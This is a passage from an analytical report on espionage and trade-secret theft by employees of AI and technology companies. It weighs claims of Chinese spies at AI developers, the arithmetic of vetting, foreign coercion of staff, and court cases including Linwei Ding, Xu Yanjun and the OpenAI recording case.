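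Coxon's stated grounds are thin. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) reported that he cited talk inside the companies, some of it joking, though he insisted the matter was serious. He accused no individual, said he did not want a witch hunt, and acknowledged that he was no specialist in security procedures. World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* noted that he had offered no evidence and reported that Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible.

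Coxon has at least seen how the companies treat their staff, and he said they do not run background checks on people working on what could be a superweapon. According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, as well as access controls and monitoring for insider risk. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Coxon was comparing AI developers with companies such as SpaceX, which work under rules for sensitive technology. A check that is strict by software-industry standards could look trivial by comparison.

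Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic each have 5,000 employees, and that every employee has the same independent chance of being a Chinese spy. For there to be a 90% chance that both companies employ at least one, as he estimates, the chance per employee has to be about 1 in 1,700, which is an average of about three spies per company. If the chance per employee is 1 in 20,000, the probability that both companies have a spy falls to about 5%.

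Three spies in a company of 5,000 would be a high rate compared with known espionage, though the secrets are valuable enough that the number isn't absurd. At the same rate, an organisation with two million people would have nearly 1,200 spies at any one time. The Defense Department employs more than two million people, and PERSEREC found 83 convicted offenders over three decades, not all of whom worked for foreign governments. Many more may have escaped notice, and the department vets its staff more thoroughly than a software company does, so the comparison weakens Coxon's estimate but doesn't refute it.

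No public prosecution has involved someone who joined either company to spy for China. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* pointed out that prosecutors have not charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer, as a foreign agent. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that there are no spies, because companies often keep quiet about thefts and Montes went undetected for 17 years. It is quite possible that at least one of the two companies employs a Chinese spy, but office talk is not enough to support a 90% probability that both do.

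### What stricter vetting would catch

Coxon wants AI developers to vet their staff more strictly. Suppose that 5,000 people apply for jobs and one of them is a spy. A check catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. On average it will catch 0.8 spies and flag 4,999 × 0.02, or about 100, honest applicants. The chance that a flagged applicant is the spy is:

0.8/(0.8 + 100) ≈ 0.8%

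If the company rejects everyone the check flags, it turns away about 100 honest people for an 80% chance of stopping one spy. If it investigates them instead, at ten hours each, a security team of five will need about five weeks. The check is still useful, because an applicant who passes has about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being a spy, compared with 1 in 5,000 before the check.

Most of the flags are wrong because spies are rare among the applicants. Impostors may be more common, since one operator can send out dozens of applications. If 50 of the 5,000 applicants were impostors, the same check would correctly flag 40 of them and wrongly flag 99 honest people, so 29% of the flags would be right. Honest applicants can also clear up most doubts about their identity quickly by bringing in the original document.

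A hidden loyalty is much harder for an honest applicant to disprove. The usual warning signs, such as relatives abroad or frequent foreign travel, are common among researchers who have done nothing wrong. Jaros and colleagues found that 44 of the 83 offenders they studied had foreign contacts who could have exposed them to pressure or persuasion. They did not compare the offenders with loyal employees, so the figure cannot show how well foreign contacts distinguish spies from other employees.

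If the company rejects only applicants who fail two checks, it will have fewer false alarms but miss more spies. If each check is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, about 24% of the people it rejects will be spies, up from 0.8%, but it will miss 36% of spies instead of 20%. In practice the errors will overlap, because a cover story good enough to pass one check will often pass the other.

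The company can avoid most of the work by checking only the people it is about to hire. If it shortlists 100 of the 5,000 applicants, it can expect about two false alarms instead of 100. It loses nothing by ignoring the rest, because a spy it doesn't hire gets no inside access. But the check then comes when a manager wants the new employee to start. Povolny told TechRadar that companies judge their recruiters on how quickly they fill posts, and that security staff usually learn about new employees only after they have a badge and a laptop.

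## Employees pressured or recruited by foreign states

A foreign state can wait until an AI developer has hired an honest person and then threaten that person or make them an offer, instead of trying to get a spy through the hiring process. Each person a fast-growing company hires is one more employee whom a state could pressure or recruit through their debts, private life or parents in another country.

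### What Chinese law asks of citizens

Warnings about Chinese employees usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to demand that help, according to a rough English translation (*PRC National Intelligence Law*, 2017). Tanner (2017) pointed out in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that earlier Chinese security laws mostly required citizens to help stop foreign spies, whereas this one repeatedly obliges them to help China's own spies.

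Tanner reads the duty broadly. No clause gives a person the right to refuse, and the law does not define intelligence work. It allows the authorities to detain or prosecute anyone who "obstructs" such work, without distinguishing obstruction from failing to help. Citizens must also protect any intelligence secrets they learn of, so an employee who reported an approach to an AI developer's security team might break Chinese law. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* likewise finds a duty to cooperate, though it adds that the law partly codifies existing practice.

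The Chinese government and Huawei, the telecommunications company, read the law more narrowly. They deny that it obliges anyone to spy abroad or break another country's laws, and they stress the words "in accordance with the law" and Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators a Chinese law firm's opinion to this effect. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the opinion relied on the wording of statutes and ignored how little that wording restrains the Chinese authorities in practice.

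Jeremy Daum, who translates Chinese legislation at Yale, thinks that many foreign commentators overstate Article 7, but also that the argument matters less than either side supposes, because the security services could pressure people before the 2017 law and would not need a statute to do so now. This is persuasive, since an officer cannot arrest an engineer in San Francisco for refusing a request, whatever Article 7 means. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, notes that several Chinese security laws claim to apply outside the country, but to enforce them there Beijing must be able to threaten something the engineer cares about.

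The law is also poor evidence about any particular employee, because it applies to more than a billion people, nearly all of whom will never hear from an intelligence officer.

### Relatives, passports and scholarships

Foreign states often gain leverage over an employee abroad through relatives at home. Officials can threaten a parent's job, liberty or medical care, or offer to improve them. Evidence at a 2023 trial in Brooklyn showed that Chinese officials who wanted a former city official to return to China from New Jersey had arranged for his elderly father to fly to the United States with a warning about what would happen to the family. In 2020, Amnesty International published accounts from Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority, who said that Chinese officials had used their relatives to extract information about other exiles. These cases show that Chinese officials put pressure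 on people abroad through their relatives, but not that anyone has done so to obtain a company's secrets.

A state can also restrict an employee's travel. Its consulate can refuse to renew their passport, or the state can impose an exit ban, which stops them from leaving the country, when they go home for a holiday. The business-law scholars Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen counted 128 foreigners, including 29 Americans, whom China had stopped from leaving between 1995 and 2019. In one of the best-known cases, China barred the American siblings Victor and Cynthia Liu from leaving between 2018 and 2021 while it sought their father, a fugitive banker. Many exit bans arise from commercial disputes or criminal investigations, and there is no public case in which China used one to make an employee hand over trade secrets. The threat is still credible, because an employee who visits family every year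 would have to give up the visits to escape it.

Scholarships can put people under obligation to a foreign state years before they have access to any secrets. The state-run China Scholarship Council pays for thousands of students to study abroad. In 2023 the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and the newsroom Correctiv examined its contracts, which required students to show loyalty to the state, stay in regular contact with a Chinese embassy or consulate, and return to China for two years after their studies. Relatives or friends act as guarantors and are liable if the student breaks the contract. A graduate who takes a job at an AI developer instead of returning may leave a parent with a large debt. It is reasonable to fear that an official could offer to cancel the debt in exchange for secrets, but no such case has been proven.

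### Money, romance and blackmail

Courts have far more evidence of payment than of threats. Only five of the 83 offenders (6%) in the Defense Department study acted under real or perceived blackmail. With so small a sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 14%. The rate could also be higher at AI developers, because the department hires mostly Americans whose close relatives live in the United States, where a foreign government can't easily threaten them.

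A person recruited through romance may think he is helping somebody he loves. Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine who guarded the embassy in Moscow in the 1980s, began a relationship with a Soviet woman who worked there. She introduced him to a KGB officer, whom she presented as her uncle. Lonetree gave the KGB information about the embassy and its staff, and a court-martial convicted him of espionage in 1987.

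States that blackmail people into spying often pay them as well. In the 1950s the KGB photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain, and threatened to expose him. Vassall passed on naval secrets for about seven years, first in Moscow and then in London, and took regular payments that helped him live well beyond his salary. He pleaded guilty in 1962 and said he had been afraid. The judge accepted that he had been pressured but thought greed was also a compelling reason, and sentenced him to 18 years.

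### Xu Yanjun and the engineer at GE Aviation

The trial of Xu Yanjun produced the most detailed public record of an approach by a foreign state to a company's employee. Xu was an officer in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. He targeted an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati, which made aircraft engines with composite fan blades that no competitor had managed to copy.

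In March 2017 a Chinese university invited the engineer to give a talk. He went about two months later, and his hosts introduced him to Xu, who used a false name and claimed to work for a science and technology association. Xu and his colleagues paid the engineer's travel costs and a fee. Such payments are quite normal for academic talks, and an engineer who enjoyed the attention could easily have accepted without suspecting anything.

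In January 2018 Xu asked the engineer for information about system specifications and the design process. By then the FBI had learned of the trip and was overseeing the engineer's replies. With GE's help, the engineer sent a two-page document that carried a warning about proprietary information. Despite the warning, Xu asked in February for a directory of the files on the engineer's work laptop, which would have let him choose what to ask for next. He also proposed a meeting in Europe, and Belgian police arrested him when he arrived in April.

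The method probably works because each request is only a little larger than the one before. By the time an employee recognises the purpose, he has already accepted money and perhaps broken a company rule, and he may fear that reporting the contact will cost him his job. The intelligence officer can then use the earlier favours to pressure him without making an explicit threat.

A jury convicted Xu in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade-secret theft, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions in 2024, and the United States sent him back to China in a prisoner exchange that November. Prosecutors did not charge the engineer.

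The case is good evidence of how an MSS officer worked, but the FBI was directing the engineer when he sent the later messages, so they cannot show whether he would have complied without its intervention. Xu had more success at a French engine manufacturer. Trial evidence described how his group used the company's Chinese employees to get malware onto a colleague's laptop. Those employees worked in China, where the state could reach them directly.

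### The two Twitter employees

Saudi Arabia obtained users' private details through two employees of Twitter, now called X. Ahmad Abouammo managed partnerships with media organisations and public figures in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running. Neither needed these details for his work, but Twitter's internal tools let both men see users' email addresses and phone numbers. Alzabarah could also see IP addresses, which can help to locate a person. This information was more useful than source code to a government that wanted to identify anonymous critics.

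The Saudis approached Abouammo through his job at Twitter, where in 2014 he dealt with Bader al-Asaker, a close aide to the future crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. When they met in London that December, al-Asaker gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later advertised for sale at $42,000. After the meeting, Abouammo looked up the private details of a prominent anonymous critic of the royal family. Al-Asaker sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father, and another $100,000 after Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015.

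Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, met al-Asaker in Washington that same month, with a Saudi marketing executive acting as intermediary. Prosecutors say he began looking up users' data within a week of returning to San Francisco and accessed more than 6,000 accounts in about six months, including at least 33 that Saudi police had asked Twitter for information about. Twitter confronted him in December 2015 and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. No court has tried him, so the charges remain allegations.

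In August 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, money laundering and falsifying a record, and acquitted him on five others. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, which matches the total of the two payments and his asking price for the watch. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions but set aside the sentence and ordered a new one. A year later the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether prosecutors could try him in San Francisco for falsifying a record, because he had made the false invoice at his home in Seattle. That question did not affect his conviction as a Saudi agent.

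Saudi Arabia paid Abouammo, an American citizen, and prosecutors did not allege that it threatened him. The case shows that a government can recruit two people inside one technology company within months through ordinary business contacts. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors describe Abdulrahman Alfozan's contacts with Saudi royalty as beginning in a similarly businesslike way, but he denies the charge.

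### When an employee says there was no choice

An employee who says he could not refuse may be telling the truth, making an excuse, or doing some of each. Yuanjun Tang, a former Chinese dissident who became an American citizen, is a recent example. Federal prosecutors charged him in August 2024 with acting as an agent of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) and reporting on other dissidents in New York. In their account, he agreed to help because he wanted to visit his ailing family in China. The MSS did not need to threaten him, since he already could not go home, and it could offer permission to visit as a reward and later withdraw it. Tang was an activist rather than a company employee, but an engineer with an elderly parent in China could face the same choice.

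American courts rarely accept this kind of pressure as a defence. To claim duress, a defendant generally has to show an immediate threat of death or serious injury, a well-founded fear that someone would carry it out, and no reasonable chance to escape. A threat to a brother's business or a mother's passport would usually not meet the first requirement, and an employee who had weeks to call the FBI would probably not meet the third.

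The law treats many coerced employees much like paid ones, although employers should not. An employee who is after money has no reason to report a foreign state's approach, but a frightened one might if the company can offer legal help and does not dismiss employees for coming forward.

### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

The most prominent recent allegation is that a Chinese intelligence asset targeted Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, an October 2026 New York Times story by Swan, Haberman and colleagues, reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen, was an intelligence asset who passed information to Beijing. According to the story, she had been a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that buys Nvidia chips, and surveillance had revealed her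 close relationship with Jensen Huang. Nvidia designs the chips on which many AI developers train their models, so its chief executive knows a good deal about their plans.

Nvidia's spokesman called the contacts "not unusual or unexpected" and compared them with Jensen Huang's meetings with thousands of other customers. Huang later acknowledged an affair. On 8 November Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation and, before it had produced any findings, said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the allegation "groundless" and a smear, according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026).

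American agencies disagree about what the intelligence means. The table is based on Reuters' *US officials divided over Chinese spying claims after Jensen Huang's return*, except for the last row, which is from The Wall Street Journal's *No Evidence China Orchestrated Jensen Huang’s Affair, Officials Brief Congress*. Apart from the remark by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, these accounts all rely on unnamed people describing classified material.

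| Source of the view | Reported view of Alice Huang |
|---|---|
| Memo by Marco Rubio, national security adviser and secretary of state | The MSS had recruited her, potentially as an asset |
| FBI | The intelligence does not show that she is an officer or an asset |
| CIA | No clear sign that she held sensitive national security information or passed it to China, though new evidence may emerge |
| Jay Clayton | Unclear whether she was an asset |
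| Officials who briefed congressional staff on 24 November | The MSS asked her for information and she was in contact with it during the affair, but there is no evidence that it directed her to spy on Jensen Huang |

The briefers also had no indication that she disclosed anything significant. They described Kang Wei, whom acquaintances call her husband, as an MSS asset who was often in touch with the agency.

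According to Reuters, the agencies agree on the underlying facts. Much of the dispute is about what contact with the MSS proves, and the National Intelligence Law makes such contact harder to interpret. The CIA says Alice Huang was in touch with the MSS because Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate. Suppose that 60 out of 100 Chinese technology executives in similar positions have such contact, and that five of the 60 pass on something valuable. The chance that an executive with contact had done so would then be 1 in 12. If only six had contact, and the same five passed something on, the chance would be 5 in 6. These numbers are invented, but they show how two officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same file. Some officials avoid the problem by defining a spy as anyone who passes China any information, for any reason.

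Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, after President Trump pressed for his return. Nvidia said that the directors were satisfied with his candour, that advice from senior officials had persuaded them he posed no national security risk, and that their investigation would continue.

In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he denied ever giving Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information. He also said he had not believed her to be a spy, and that the government had never given him a defensive briefing, a warning officials sometimes give to people targeted by a foreign service. If officials were as alarmed as Swan and colleagues reported, the omission was strange. He could hardly guard against a suspicion nobody had told him about. He could, however, have told his board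 about the relationship, and he conceded that he had not.

Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) also reported from the hearing that Alice Huang contacted him for information while she was detained in Singapore. He spoke to Nvidia's general counsel, who he believed then raised the matter with the Commerce Department. She later asked him for a job at Nvidia in China. A close relationship can thus bring influence, and possibly a place inside the company, even if no documents change hands. Neither episode shows that she was acting for the MSS, and people ask their lovers for help and jobs for ordinary reasons.

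He remains chief executive. The House Intelligence Committee has asked him to appear at a classified hearing on 9 December, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Alice Huang features in two Justice Department investigations into the diversion of chips to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The public evidence so far does not prove recruitment or coercion.

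### What is known about AI developers

There are no publicly proven cases of a foreign state coercing or recruiting an employee of an AI developer. This excludes Twitter, which was a social network when Saudi Arabia recruited its staff, and Nvidia, whose main business is chips. Anthropic has warned investors about outsiders who press employees for data, but it has not described an instance.

Gladstone AI, the consultancy that described lax habits at AI developers, has made the strongest claims about pressure on their researchers. In April 2025, its report *America's Superintelligence Project* argued that the leading developers employ many Chinese citizens whom Beijing could reach through their families. The report draws on interviews with AI researchers, data-centre specialists and former intelligence and special-forces personnel, most of them unnamed. Gladstone's founders tell a second-hand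 story about Chinese students at Berkeley who panicked during a power cut because they could not report to their handlers.

People who discuss such pressure have good reasons to remain anonymous, particularly if they have relatives in China. But their anonymity prevents anyone outside Gladstone from checking how many separate people described coercion, or whether any of them had experienced it. The Berkeley story, even if true, is about students and does not establish what they reported. The report makes a plausible case that developers are vulnerable, but adds little evidence that a state has exploited that vulnerability.

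China's treatment of AI researchers at home is better documented. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain them as a bargaining chip. The following month The Information, a technology news site, reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had handed in their passports. Beijing evidently regards what these people know as a national asset and is willing to restrict their travel to protect it. Officials could easily press a Chinese researcher at an American company during a visit home, but the reports do not show that they have done so.

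Coerced employees are also less likely than other thieves to appear in the public record. Those who give in have good reason to stay silent, and those who refuse may also say nothing, because reporting the pressure could endanger a relative and lead the employer to restrict their access. A few cases could therefore have occurred without even the employers knowing.

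## Employees who take secrets for themselves or a new employer

Court records contain far more about employees who steal for their own benefit than about those whom a foreign state has planted or coerced. Employers can sue over the first kind of theft, and prosecutors can usually prove it without revealing an intelligence source. The most detailed record of a theft from an AI developer is in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Prosecutors charged him with trade-secret theft in March 2024 and added charges of espionage for China in February 2025.

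### Linwei Ding's other jobs

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps graphics processors run AI efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the machines and the programs that control them. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such documents to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

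News reports give different totals for what he took, mainly because they count different things. Prosecutors said he transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They identified only 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

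About three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese company developing software to speed up AI training. According to the emails, the executive had offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips.

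Google was still paying him, and he did not tell it about either company. In November 2023 he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. A few days later he sent Zhisuan's staff a document about their experience with Google's computing platform. It included the claim that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

The indictment does not allege that Rongshu asked for Google's files. Ding started looking for work in China in May 2022, the same month he began copying them, so he may have been collecting material to make himself more valuable to a new employer.

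### How Google found out

Google logged file transfers, ran software to detect data leaving its network, and restricted network access for employees travelling in China. Ding's method of copying the documents helped him avoid immediate detection, and Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account during a trip to China.

A Google investigator questioned Ding on 8 December. Ding said he had kept the files as evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and he resigned on 26 December.

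Google learned of the investor presentation around 29 December. It locked Ding's laptop, searched his network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China.

Google therefore took 19 months to discover the first upload, although its logs had recorded his activity. If the investigator had searched those logs on 8 December, Google would probably have found the earlier uploads before he resigned. Google searched them only after learning about his start-up, and it could have learned about the start-up only because he was promoting it in public. A thief who kept quiet about a new venture might have left without a search.

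### Documents that thousands could read

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. He faced one count of each crime for each of seven categories of documents.

His lawyers had argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files he copied, and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently. Prosecutors alleged that Google had restricted the secrets named in the indictment to employees who needed them for their work. Both claims could be true, since prosecutors called only about one in twelve of the copied documents a trade secret.

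A document that 160,000 people can read may still be a trade secret if outsiders do not know what it contains. Google's employees had all signed agreements to keep its information confidential, and the company could also cite its training, badges and logs. A start-up with none of these would find it harder to make the same argument.

Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, also told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". That is no defence to theft, which requires intent but not use, transfer or sale. In June 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the theft verdicts. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

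### What Ding intended when he copied the files

On the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew, when he stole the secrets, that the Chinese government would benefit, but their evidence of his interest in the government dated from the last months of 2023. He had circulated slides citing national AI policies and prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, through which the government offers money or posts to experts abroad who bring their skills to China. An internal Zhisuan memo listed government agencies and universities as possible customers.

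By then the main uploads had been over for months. At a hearing after the trial, Chhabria said it was "very hard for me to conclude that he had that intent in April" from what Ding did in September or October.

Prosecutors answered that Ding had planned from May 2022 to make his company succeed by working with the Chinese state. They also argued that in December 2023, when he was already pursuing government customers, he had downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his laptop, which they considered part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never argued to the jury that the December download was itself a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" at trial. The espionage verdicts might therefore have had a better chance if prosecutors had presented the same evidence differently.

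Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage on 20 August. He wrote that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. At most, he wrote, the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

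A seller can make money from a government and also benefit it, as when a ministry buys a good supercomputer. Ding would have been at much greater risk of an espionage conviction if he had copied the files in November 2023 with such a customer in mind.

His disorganisation may have helped him too. Atkins (2026) reported that the ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, noted that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to benefit a state. He barely seemed to have a plan for his own company, which makes it hard to show that he was following a long-term plan to help China.

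As early as April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the espionage charges go to trial.

### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement so that Ding could care for his eight-year-old son, and argued that the publicity had ended his career. Chhabria thought a sentence without prison would neither reflect the seriousness of the crime nor deter others, and called the crime a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", Mint reported. Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint reported the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced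 to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported it as $2,500.

Having a sentence one day short of a year may matter more to Ding than the fine. He is a permanent resident, and a theft sentence of a year or more can count as an "aggravated felony" in immigration law, which makes deportation very hard to avoid. His lawyers have said he may be deported anyway.

In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2023 law that the government had first applied in February 2026. According to King & Spalding's *US sanctions foreign companies and executive for brokering trade secrets*, the law covers foreign persons who knowingly engage in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens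 national security, foreign policy or the economy. The president decides whether those conditions are met, and does not have to convince a jury or show that a foreign government benefited. The State Department could therefore penalise Ding's alleged backers two months after the espionage case against him failed.

MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Ding signed an agreement to give a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. Both might be true if the money never arrived, or if MiraclePlus does not count an affiliate's investment as its own. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to AP's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied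 to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage verdicts, and Ding is appealing to overturn his theft convictions. Because the jury convicted him of espionage before the judge acquitted him, an appeals court could restore those verdicts without another trial. Ding would then face a new and possibly much longer sentence.

### The recordings at OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, has also moved from talk of espionage to a narrower charge. He joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a small recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it about half a dozen times that month, AP reported, citing the criminal complaint.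 OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him entering and checking behind the television. The complaint also describes a second recorder in a bag he had left unattended. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

Prosecutors say investigators found 540 recordings on one of the employee's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. Prosecutors also say he made AI-generated transcripts, renamed recordings to describe their contents and uploaded some to an online storage service. His phone allegedly contained pictures of a "strategic partnership" document marked confidential, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

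The recordings of OpenAI date from throughout September, but investigators believe the recorder behind the television was installed around the 28th, so some of the recordings must have come from another device or an earlier installation. Most of the 540 recordings were apparently not of OpenAI meetings, so Alfozan may just record a great deal. But that would not explain why he hid a recorder in a room he had no authority to enter, if he did.

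Prosecutors also allege that the defendant communicated frequently with people affiliated with the Saudi government. They say he had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby, due to leave three days after his arrest. They also say the Saudi government originally paid for the wife's and child's tickets, and that a member of the Saudi military booked them a flight to Qatar after the original one was cancelled. The defence replied that this person is the wife's brother-in-law, that she left because of a visa problem and that she plans to return, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

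That is a reasonable explanation for the second booking, because the Saudi state is a very large employer and many Saudis abroad will have a relative who works for it. It does not explain why the government would have paid for the first tickets, although governments sometimes pay for citizens' travel for innocent reasons.

Senior officials made claims that went beyond the charge. Kash Patel, the FBI director, said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case had national security implications, according to the Hindustan Times. But in mid-November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that the defendant had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government.

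At a hearing on 24 November, one of them, Nick Parker, said that investigators "certainly have found evidence that the defendant had trade-secret material on his computer", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The two statements can both be true, because an OpenAI engineer may have secret material on a computer for ordinary reasons. It is theft only if he took it without authorisation and with the required intent. Prosecutors also objected that the defence was treating their investigation as finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), so they may still add charges.

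Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October because he thought Alfozan might flee, but granted it in November, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan has to pay half of the $1 million bond, and three old friends are guaranteeing the rest. Alfozan must also wear a location monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California, and he may not contact OpenAI employees, according to EFE's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026).

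His lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove "illusory". The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### xAI against Li and OpenAI

Most disputes about departing employees go to civil courts, where the former employer need only prove its claim on the balance of probabilities. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It alleged that he copied confidential files before leaving, after selling about $7 million of xAI shares. According to The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI*, xAI said its routine security monitoring found the copying on 11 August, eight days before he was due to start at OpenAI. The company also said he had admitted in writing, at a meeting with lawyers present, to taking files and trying to conceal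 it. Li has denied wrongdoing.

On 2 September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI connected with generative AI. Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reported that the order also stopped him from discussing the technology with his new employer. A temporary restraining order is meant to prevent harm while a court considers a dispute. The judge must find the claim strong enough to justify the restriction, but does not decide whether anyone stole anything.

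xAI was much less successful against OpenAI itself. In a separate suit, filed that September, it accused OpenAI of poaching eight employees in order to obtain source code and other secrets. Lin dismissed the claim in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. xAI had described employees who took files and then joined a rival, but had alleged no facts to show that the rival asked for the files or used them.

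She gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint and refused its request for six months to investigate. She said xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The new version focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. In June Lin dismissed this version too and barred xAI from trying again. xAI had not shown that Li disclosed secrets in the presentation or that OpenAI had induced him to misappropriate any, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. Asking a candidate to describe past work is an ordinary part of a job interview. OpenAI called the suit baseless and part of a harassment campaign by Elon Musk, xAI's founder.

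These rulings do not establish that OpenAI received nothing. They put a company in xAI's position in a difficult spot because the rival holds most of the evidence of what it did with the company's files, and the company cannot demand that evidence until it has alleged enough facts to avoid dismissal. But if companies could demand it sooner, a developer that lost several engineers to a competitor could search the competitor's records on little more than suspicion, and might learn the competitor's secrets.

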